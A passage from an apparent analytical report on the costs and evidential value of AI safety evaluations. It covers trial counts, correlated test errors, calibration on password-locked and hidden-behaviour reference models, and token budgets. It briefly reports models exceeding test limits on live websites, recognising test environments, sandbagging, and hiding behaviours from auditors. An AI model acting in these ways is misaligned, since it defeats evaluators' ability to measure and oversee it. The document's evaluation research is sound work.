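Anthropic learned from the incidents that a model might act this recklessly, which its earlier checks had not shown, and it has since added tests for this behaviour. But it learned this by accident, and other people bore some of the harm, so the lesson is a poor argument for leaving a connection open.

### Safer tests can be less realistic

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company considered these much less severe and said their real-world impact was minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says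 access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

Cutting the connection protects outsiders but can weaken the test. A criminal using a model can let it look up documentation, download tools and study the target. Without those aids, the test is less sensitive, because the model may fail at something it could do after release and the evaluator will then record a clean result. An isolated environment may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is in a test.

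Suppose that running the test offline lowers its sensitivity from the base-case 0.8 to 0.7. EVSI drops from $26.5 million to $22 million, and the net value from about $7.3 million to $2.7 million. The safeguard is then worth having if it prevents more than about $4.6 million of expected harm. If sensitivity fell below 0.64, the offline test would cost more than it is worth, and the developer would have to find a safer way to go online, use a different test, or decide without one. These figures are illustrative, and a test that doesn't need the internet would lose no sensitivity offline.

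Anthropic's follow-up work shows how hard it is to restore the lost realism. The company built a simulated exercise that recreated features of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of the incidents, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

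There are options between an open internet connection and none. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, but allows exceptions where the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the limits of the test. It also asks them to state those limits in the prompt, to monitor runs as they happen, and to check beforehand that the task is solvable. Checking that the task is solvable makes the test both more accurate and safer. If the intended target is unreachable, a model's failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability, and the model is more likely to look for another target.

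### Which cost dominates

For a frontier developer, delay is usually the largest cost of a test that holds up a release. Running all of HAL eight times costs about $320,000, as much as five hours of delay in the base case. Even $720,000, the top of the projected range for a single pass, equals only about half a day of delay. If the test runs alongside other work, it causes no delay, and most of the routine cost is likely to be staff and secure facilities. A serious accident could cost more than all of these, so a developer should be much more reluctant to cut spending on containment than on computing.

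An outside evaluator has no release revenue to lose, so its main costs are runs and staff. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, and that comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. Stricter containment rules add to the cost. Academic groups, journalists and public institutes may therefore have to skip tests that would cost a developer less than a day's delay. Developers could easily fund these tests, but an evaluator that relies on their money is less independent of them.

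## How many trials to buy when the harm is rare

The base case assumes a fixed sensitivity and false-alarm rate for the test. When a test consists of many trials, both rates depend on how many the developer runs. The number matters most when the harm is rare. A model that answers one prompt in 10,000 harmfully will probably give no harmful answers in a small test, but at 100 million prompts a day it would give 10,000.

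AdvBench is a public benchmark of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of language models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur works out how much a developer learns if it runs all of them and the model gives no harmful answer.

### The evidence in a clean result

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's harm rate, which is the share of prompts that it answers harmfully. If the model is dangerous, the rate is p_u. If it is acceptably safe, the rate is a lower figure, p_s. A dangerous model answers any one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − p_u, so if its answers are independent, it gets through n prompts without a harmful one with probability (1 − p_u)^n. A safe model does so with probability (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

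[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety. Kaur sets p_s at half of p_u because safety reports most often claim a 50 per cent reduction in harm. With 520 prompts, the formula gives:

| Harm rates compared | Dangerous model passes clean | Safe model passes clean | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
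| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 |

At a harm rate of 1 per cent, a clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by almost 14. At 0.1 per cent it divides them by only 1.3, because most dangerous models would also pass. The developer can still report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the harm rate on prompts like these is below 0.57 per cent.

A single harmful answer can be evidence of danger or of safety, depending on how rare the harm is. Out of 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1 per cent would give about five harmful answers, and one with a rate of 0.5 per cent would give two or three. Exactly one harmful answer therefore favours the safer model, multiplying the odds of danger by 0.15. If the rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, one harmful answer multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, which is stronger evidence of danger than a clean result would be of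 safety.

### How many clean answers permit release

Suppose the payoffs are those of the base case, but the prior is 0.2. The release threshold is still 0.10, so without a test the developer would withhold the model. The odds of danger are 1 to 4, and they have to fall to 1 to 9 before release is worthwhile. A clean result must therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most 4/9, which requires

n ≥ ln(4/9) / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)].

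The developer needs 161 prompts to compare rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, 1,621 to compare 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, and 16,218 to compare 0.01 and 0.005 per cent. A harm that is ten times rarer therefore requires about ten times as many prompts.

The 520-prompt benchmark is thus large enough at the highest of these rates, where a result of zero harmful answers cuts the probability of danger from 20 per cent to 1.8 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the same result cuts the probability only to 16 per cent, and the developer should still withhold the model. A test with fewer prompts than the minimum has no value for this release decision, because even zero harmful answers, the most reassuring result possible, would not justify release.

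These minimums assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, which is fewer than the 161 needed even at a harm rate of 1 per cent. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence. Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. For the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, so the 1,640 answers were not all independent trials.

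Improving a test can help more than adding trials. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign, in which specialists adapt each attempt to the last, that succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is low enough to justify release by itself. With the same payoffs and a prior of 0.2, the campaign is worth 54 before costs. If it also succeeded against 85 per cent of safe models, the ratio would be 0.67 and a single campaign would be worth nothing. The developer therefore has to estimate both rates, the first on a reference model known to have the capability. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the specialists try, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

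### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Economists have studied this problem since 1984, when Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that the first small amount of information can have zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the theorem's conditions:

- There are finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible results.
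- The probability of each result changes smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero.
- The best response to each result also changes continuously from what the decision-maker would do with no information.

If larger amounts of information are useful, the value of information must then rise at an increasing rate over some range. A decision-maker who followed the usual rule of buying a little and continuing until the returns diminish would stop too early.

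Prompts come in whole numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a benchmark, but the release decision shows the effect in an extreme form. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the simplest explanation. When there are only a few possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, so information that barely moves a prior inside one of these ranges can't change the action. A developer whose prior is 0.2 won't change its decision until its belief falls to 0.10.

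The effect disappears in two cases that matter for release decisions. One is when the prior is exactly at the threshold, where any evidence is enough to change the decision. In the illustrative base case, with harm rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, a single prompt is worth $450,000 at a prior of 0.10, but even 160 prompts are worth nothing at a prior of 0.2.

The other exception is a task that only dangerous models can complete. Suppose they complete it once in a hundred attempts. A developer with the base-case prior of 0.05 would otherwise release the model, and one success would prove that it should not, so one attempt is also worth $450,000 (0.05 × 0.01 × 900, in millions). A developer that plans to release can therefore benefit from even a few attempts at such a task, but one that plans to withhold needs a long run of failures before it can change its mind.

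The result also depends on the kind of decision. Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues (2023), in *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process*, study a firm that forecasts demand and loses money in proportion to the square of its error. The firm can adjust its forecast slightly after every observation, so each observation is worth less than the one before. A developer that must either release a model or withhold it can't make small adjustments.

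Radner and Stiglitz's result implies that buyers should concentrate their spending on information rather than spread it over small purchases. Suppose a developer has ten models, each with a prior of 0.2, the base-case payoffs and its own release decision. It can afford 1,000 prompts to test whether a model's harm rate is 1 or 0.5 per cent. It gains nothing if it gives each model 100 prompts, but can expect to gain about $38 million if it spends all 1,000 on one model.

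### Choosing the number of trials

*The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) gives the rule for choosing a sample size in advance, which is to pick the number of trials that maximises the value of the sample minus its cost. To apply it, the developer calculates EVSI for a range of sizes and subtracts the price of the trials from each. It should keep adding trials while the expected net value rises, but it must also continue through any initial range where EVSI is zero. It should also check that the best size has a positive net value.

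The illustrative figures below use a prior of 0.2, base-case payoffs, and harm rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent. Each trial costs $10,000, a deliberately high price that might apply if specialists had to grade every answer. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Trials | Most harmful answers that still permit release | EVSI | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Release never justified | 0 | −1.0 |
| 300 | 1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
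| 520 | 2 | 22.1 | 16.9 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 37.8 | 27.8 |
| 2,000 | 13 | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 67.2 | 37.2 |

The best size lies between 2,000 and 3,000 trials. A perfect test would be worth 80, and 3,000 trials already capture most of that value. Moscarini and Smith prove that with finitely many states and actions, the value of one more trial eventually falls exponentially, so a large cut in price raises the best sample size only moderately. In this example, each tenfold cut adds roughly 4,000 to 5,000 trials.

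The pass mark matters as much as the number of trials. With 520 trials, the test is worth only 4.9 to a developer that accepts no harmful answers, compared with 22.1 if it accepts up to two. Under the stricter rule, running more than about 300 trials reduces the test's value, because a safe model with a harm rate of 0.5 per cent will eventually give a harmful answer and fail. With 1,000 trials, fewer than one safe model in a hundred would pass. The developer should therefore set the number of trials and the pass mark together.

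### Stopping when the estimate is precise

A developer doesn't have to fix the number of trials in advance. AISI's free tool, optstop, ends an evaluation early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes and tests it. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some frontier evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, so unnecessary repetition is expensive.

As results come in, optstop recalculates a credible interval, the range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability, by default 97 per cent. It stops when the interval is narrower than a target the evaluator chooses (five percentage points in the tests described below) or is no longer shrinking appreciably. The tool applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to whole groups of tasks, so it can drop a task whose result is clear and continue with the others.

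Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring (pass or fail, a graded scale and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. In each setting, the model completed all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials while optstop recorded the point at which it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57 to 97 per cent of the trials. The scores at the stopping points differed from the scores from all the trials by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most. A pooled analysis found no meaningful bias from stopping early, although three of the nine settings were inconclusive when analysed separately.

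Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, because optstop may stop before the first one occurs. If the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. The interval must then narrow to one point to meet a five-point target.

None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5 per cent. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65 per cent. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7 per cent. With it, the tool ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8 per cent. The simulation switched the safeguard on when the estimated rate was below 10 per cent, though, and the default threshold is 1 per cent. With the default, an early estimate of 2.7 per cent might have kept the safeguard from coming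 on in time. An evaluator looking for a rare capability should probably raise the threshold.

An estimate's precision doesn't determine how useful it is for a decision. Suppose a developer will withhold any model that succeeds at a hacking task more than 10 per cent of the time, and the model succeeds in 15 of its first 30 independent attempts. The true rate could easily be 35 or 65 per cent, but it is almost certainly above 10 per cent, so the developer already knows to withhold the model. Narrowing that range to five percentage points would take about 1,900 attempts, and those after the first 30 would add nothing to the decision.

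When a harm is rare, the estimate of its rate can become precise long before it is useful. After 520 clean answers, the developer knows the harm rate to within one percentage point, but that interval includes both 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent. If the developer has to distinguish between those two rates, then with a prior of 0.2 it needs at least 1,621 prompts before it can release the model.

Pilditch contrasts precision rules with rules that stop once the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough, and argues that precision rules suit evaluators who want to describe how well a model performs. For a release decision, the developer should instead stop when further trials are worth less than they cost. In the 520-prompt test that tolerates two harmful answers, for example, the developer can stop at the third harmful answer, because no later result would permit release. A model with a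 harm rate of 1 per cent would reach that point after about 300 prompts on average. Tools like optstop still help here by freeing money and time for trials that could change the decision.

### Running an easy test first

A developer can also run fewer trials by making the task easier, as HonestCyberEval does, so that a dangerous model succeeds often instead of rarely. Many safe models will succeed too, so the developer follows up a success with a harder test.

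Suppose the easy test has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. The developer runs the base-case test (sensitivity 0.8, false-alarm rate 0.1) only on models that the easy test flags, and withholds a model only if both tests flag it. The prior is again 0.05, and the payoffs are the same as in the base case.

Of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous. The easy test flags 49.5 of them on average, along with 380 of the 950 safe models. The developer therefore needs the costly test for about 43 per cent of models. That test then flags 39.6 of the dangerous models and 38 of the safe ones. If the two tests' errors are independent given the model's true state, the combined sensitivity is 0.792 and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.04. The value of the design before costs is

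0.05 × 0.792 × 900 − 0.95 × 0.04 × 100 ≈ 31.8.

The base-case test alone is worth 26.5, and the easy test alone about 6.6. Adding the easy test slightly increases the number of dangerous models that get through but cuts false alarms from 95 per 1,000 models to 38. The developer loses nothing by skipping the costly base-case test after a clean result on the easy one. Fewer than one in a thousand of those models is dangerous, and a flag from the base-case test would raise the probability of danger to only about 0.7 per cent, far below the release threshold.

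The two-stage design adds more value by reducing delay than by improving accuracy. In the base case, the two-week test delays every model the developer goes on to release, at an expected cost of 18.2. In the two-stage design, it delays only models that fail the easy test and then pass the costly one, about 35 per cent of the total, which reduces the expected cost to 7.4. If the easy test takes one day and costs $100,000 to run, the net value of the two-stage design is about 22.5, compared with 7.3 for the base-case test alone.

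These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests tend to flag the same safe models, the second corrects fewer mistakes. The figures also assume that the easy test is easier for every kind of dangerous model. If its sensitivity were 0.8 instead of 0.99, the developer would release a fifth of the dangerous models without running the costly test, and the value before costs would fall to 25, less than the base-case test provides alone. The design would still have a higher net value because it avoids so much delay, but a developer facing a larger release loss might do better to run the costly test on every model.

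## A release gate of twelve tests whose errors are correlated

The assumption that tests err independently matters even more when a developer runs twelve tests and releases a model only if it passes all of them. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how well such a release gate works when its tests tend to err together.

In Pollanen's example, a developer has 500 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The developer expects from experience that about 2 per cent of them, or 10, are acceptable because they meet its quality or safety requirement. It runs 12 benchmarks on each checkpoint. Each benchmark passes 30 per cent of unacceptable checkpoints (a sensitivity of 0.7) and fails 5 per cent of acceptable ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.05). These figures are assumptions, and the results below are calculated from them, not measured on any developer's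 tests.

If the benchmarks' errors were independent, an unacceptable checkpoint would have about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of passing all 12 (0.3 to the twelfth power).

### One factor behind every score

Pollanen represents dependence by giving each checkpoint a hidden score on each test:

score = √ρ × shared factor + √(1 − ρ) × test-specific noise

A checkpoint passes a test if its score is above a cut-off, which Pollanen sets to match the assumed error rates. The shared factor is the same for all 12 tests, while the noise differs from test to test. Both follow a standard normal distribution. For an unacceptable checkpoint, the shared factor represents how strongly the tests as a group tend to miss the flaw, perhaps because they probe the same skill or reuse the same data. They could also all miss it because the model recognises when it is being tested.

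ρ is the correlation between the scores on any two tests among checkpoints of the same kind, acceptable or unacceptable. If ρ is zero, the tests err independently, and if it is near one, the whole suite is hardly better than a single test. The developer in the example assumes that ρ is 0.2 without measuring it. The table compares the results under that assumption with the results if ρ is actually 0.4.

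| Tests a checkpoint must pass | Share of cleared checkpoints that are acceptable (ρ = 0.2) | Expected false releases (ρ = 0.2) | Share acceptable (ρ = 0.4) | Expected false releases (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 0.569 | 7.2 | 0.265 | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.792 | 2.3 | 0.402 | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.937 | 0.4 | 0.616 | 4.3 |

Each test is as accurate as before, but the tests now miss the same checkpoints more often. An unacceptable checkpoint's chance of passing all 12 tests rises from about one in 1,200 to about one in 110. This lowers the acceptable share by 0.32, roughly twice the effect of letting checkpoints fail one test.

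The size of the correlation can reverse a release decision. With the illustrative base-case payoffs, releasing a checkpoint is worthwhile only if its chance of being unacceptable is below 10 per cent. At a correlation of 0.2, a checkpoint that passes every test has a 6.3 per cent chance of being unacceptable, and releasing it would gain about $37 million on average. At 0.4, that chance is 38 per cent, and releasing it would lose about $284 million on average. These probabilities apply to a checkpoint picked before testing, and may differ if the developer picks a favourite from those that pass.

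### Buying reliability with more tests

Suppose the developer wants 99 per cent of cleared checkpoints to be acceptable. No gate with these 12 tests achieves that, even at the assumed correlation. To reach 99 per cent, a gate that required a pass on every test would need 22 tests if the correlation were 0.2 and 216 if it were 0.4.

Pollanen also calculates suite sizes for a pool with 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, with the same error rates and the same target:

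| Correlation | Tests needed, all of which a model must pass | Share of acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The last column falls because every added test gives an acceptable model another chance to fail. Pollanen proves that, as such a suite grows, the share of cleared models that are acceptable approaches 100 per cent, while the share of acceptable models that are cleared approaches zero. If the tests are independent, the developer can avoid this loss by tolerating some failures. Requiring 24 passes out of 40 meets the target and clears nearly every acceptable model. At a correlation of 0.3, no gate with 40 tests meets the target. With 80 tests, the only gate that meets it requires all 80 passes and rejects 72 per cent of the acceptable models.

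No developer is likely to have 5,182 tests of equal quality. At that correlation, a developer would do better to look for a different kind of test than to add more of the same kind.

### How strongly do real errors correlate?

The best measurements of correlated errors come from AI graders, which are models that score other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine graders from seven model families judge 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

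More accurate graders can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies, which were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time and whose errors had a correlation of 0.56. Errors by a frontier model and a weaker open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five weaker graders to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent graders, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three frontier models alone reached the right majority verdict slightly more often than this more independent panel of 11.

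These figures come from graders rather than release tests, and they are correlations between verdicts marked right or wrong, whereas Pollanen's ρ applies to hidden scores. A given ρ produces a smaller correlation between verdicts. For example, if each test passes half of the models, a ρ of 0.4 gives a correlation of about 0.26 between passes. The grader results therefore suggest that a ρ of 0.4 is quite plausible for similar tests.

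### Two meanings of "unknown error rates"

A developer that doesn't know a test's sensitivity can still estimate the test's value if it can assign a probability to each possible sensitivity. For a single test, only the mean sensitivity matters. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) shows more generally that the probability of one event depends only on the mean of the uncertain probability, while the probabilities in a series of n trials depend on its first n moments. The spread therefore matters once there are two or more trials, so uncertainty that doesn't affect the value of one test can greatly reduce the value of a second.

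At a prior of 0.2, the illustrative base-case test is worth $36 million, which is the $72 million gained on safe models minus the $36 million lost on dangerous models that the test misses.

The developer considers adding a second test with the same error rates and releasing the model only if both results are clean. If the misses are independent, both tests miss a dangerous model 4 per cent of the time, and the loss from misses falls from 36 to 7.2. Extra false alarms cost 7.2, so the second test is worth a net 21.6.

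Suppose instead that the sensitivity is 0.95 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 otherwise, and that it is the same for both tests. The average is still 0.8, and one test is still worth 36. But both tests now miss a dangerous model 13 per cent of the time, and the second test adds only 5.4. In general,

P(both miss) = (1 − average sensitivity)² + variance of the sensitivity,

which here is 0.04 + 0.09. At base-case costs, a second two-week test run after the first would add about 12 or 13 in running costs and delay. It is worth buying if the misses are independent, but not if the tests share this uncertainty.

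Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when sources are positively dependent, the value of each added source can fall very quickly, and even an unlimited number of sources can be worth much less than perfect information. In the example, if the lower sensitivity were 0.1, equal to the false-alarm rate, the tests could not distinguish the dangerous models with that sensitivity from safe ones. An unlimited number of tests would then be worth 44, compared with 80 for perfect information.

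Correlation can also make a pair of tests more informative. In Pollanen's example, two tests each pass half of the good models and half of the bad ones, so either test is useless alone. If the tests always agree on good models and always disagree on bad ones, the pair identifies every model correctly. In a less extreme case, which is more likely in practice, the two base-case tests raise false alarms on exactly the same safe models but miss dangerous ones independently. The second test then causes no extra false alarms and adds 28.8 instead of 21.6. The developer therefore needs to know which errors the tests share, as well as how many.

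### Why the error rates are hard to measure

A developer can measure sensitivity only on models it knows to be dangerous, and the false-alarm rate only on models it knows to be safe. Few models of either kind exist. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) notes that there are only a few known natural cases in which a model had a capability that testers failed to bring out. Showing that a model lacks a capability is also difficult, because some untried prompt might reveal it.

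Finding out a model's true state can take a large experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. For a typical task, the plausible effect of access to models ranged from lowering the success rate by about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Whether a benchmark was right to flag such models depends on which of these abilities the developer counts as dangerous.

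Results from earlier models may not carry over either. Each generation differs from the last, and error rates depend on the test procedure as well as the model, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out. Pollanen allows pooling across releases only if the chances of passing stay stable, and warns that checkpoints from one training run don't automatically count as independent observations. If there are 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, certifying the 99 per cent target directly from data could require testing about 221,000 labelled unacceptable candidates and having the gate reject them all.

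Public leaderboards give many scores but don't show which models are truly acceptable. Without further assumptions, the scores cannot identify the tests' error rates, the correlation between their errors, or the share of unacceptable models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores across models. Strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks and weak ones badly, even when the benchmarks share no blind spots, so this figure does not measure the correlation between errors. Estimating Pollanen's ρ requires comparing unacceptable models with one another, and acceptable models with one another.

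Medicine has the same difficulty. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) combines tests using formulas that assume independence, partly because manufacturers usually report each test's accuracy but not how its errors relate to those of other tests. Statisticians can estimate accuracy without knowing who is ill by comparing the results of several tests on the same patients. But *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that these estimates can be biased if they ignore correlated errors, which may arise because the tests measure the same biological marker or all work better on severe cases.

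### Calibrating a test on reference models

One remedy is to build reference models whose true capabilities the developer knows. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to confirm that a capability was present, then check whether other methods recovered it. On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance.

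Such a check can be worth more than another test. In the example where the test's sensitivity is either 0.95 or 0.2, a developer that learned the true figure would use the test if it were 0.95 and withhold the model if it were 0.2. This would raise the value of one test from 36 to 50.4. Trying the test on one representative reference model adds 9 on average, and trying it on three adds about 12.5. A second uncalibrated test adds only 5.4. The developer may also be able to reuse the calibration for later releases if the new models are similar enough.

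It is hard to make reference models that resemble real ones. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent try to identify the behaviours. Averaged across its tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2 per cent on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The researchers don't know which type future models will resemble most.

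Part of that gap might reflect how strongly each model showed its behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore matched their models on how often they displayed a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. Methods that inspect a model's internal workings still varied widely in how well they detected the quirk, depending on how the researchers had trained it in. More realistic training often made the quirk harder to find. Training can also damage a reference model's other abilities, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends that developers check for this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report having too few models and testing teams to estimate detection rates.

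Calibration on unrepresentative models can be worse than none. If the test caught 95 per cent of reference models but only 20 per cent of real dangerous ones, the developer in the example would value the test at 63 but lose 72 on average by releasing after clean results. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend checking tools against many types of reference model, which would give the developer a range of sensitivities. With these payoffs and a prior of 0.2, the test has value before costs only if its sensitivity is above 0.6. The developer doesn't need to know which type its own model resembles if sensitivity is above 0.6 for every type, but if it is above 0.6 for only some, whether the test is worth buying depends on that resemblance.

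## How the token budget changes what a test can detect

A test's sensitivity also depends on how long the evaluator lets the model work. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each run can use. A model that hits the limit fails the task, even if it was close to finishing. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with a limit of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62.

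### What AISI found at large budgets

In March 2026, AISI and the testing company Irregular gave recent models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

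AISI's *More compute, more capability* followed in July. It expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite in May would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. The 14-hour estimate therefore probably comes from extending a fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-run trend because the best models solved so many tasks without the limit that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

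In the technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same scaffold. Models could submit many answers in one run, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table compares scores at the highest token budget typical of published evaluations with scores at a larger budget.

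| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

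The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues more cautiously say the plateau could also come from the scaffold or the automated grader.

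More attempts helped on HealthBench, though longer ones didn't. Splitting the largest budget across ten separate runs, and counting a success if any gave a good answer, raised the success rate from 50 to 78 per cent. On FrontierMath the same change raised it only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, because most of those problems need one long run. An evaluator therefore has to choose both the length of each attempt and the number of attempts.

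Newer models often gain more from a larger budget. AISI found that one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours as its budget grew. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. In the technical paper, most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently rather than from using fewer tokens.

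This pattern may not be general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. This is compatible with the results of McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved faster with added tokens on hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench but saw little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. A developer testing for hacking should expect a fixed budget to miss more of each new model's ability, while one testing medical or biological advice should check before assuming the same.

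### Buying sensitivity

These results are success rates on tasks, and their effect on a test's sensitivity depends on the pass mark. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. If the pass mark is 20 per cent and the developer flags any model that exceeds it, this model is flagged only with the larger budget. The larger the share of dangerous models that behave this way, the lower the test's sensitivity with the smaller budget.

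In the base case, EVSI is 45s − 9.5. The table below gives EVSI in millions of dollars at three illustrative sensitivities, along with its net value at base-case costs.

| Sensitivity | EVSI | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | −6.5 |
| 0.8 | 26.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.95 | 33.25 | 14.2 |

The developer should compare each increase in sensitivity with its cost. Raising sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 13.5 to EVSI, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 6.75. If the second increase took more than about five extra days, the delay would cost more than the added sensitivity is worth. Below a sensitivity of about 0.21, the test has no value, because even a flag would leave the probability of danger under the 10 per cent release threshold.

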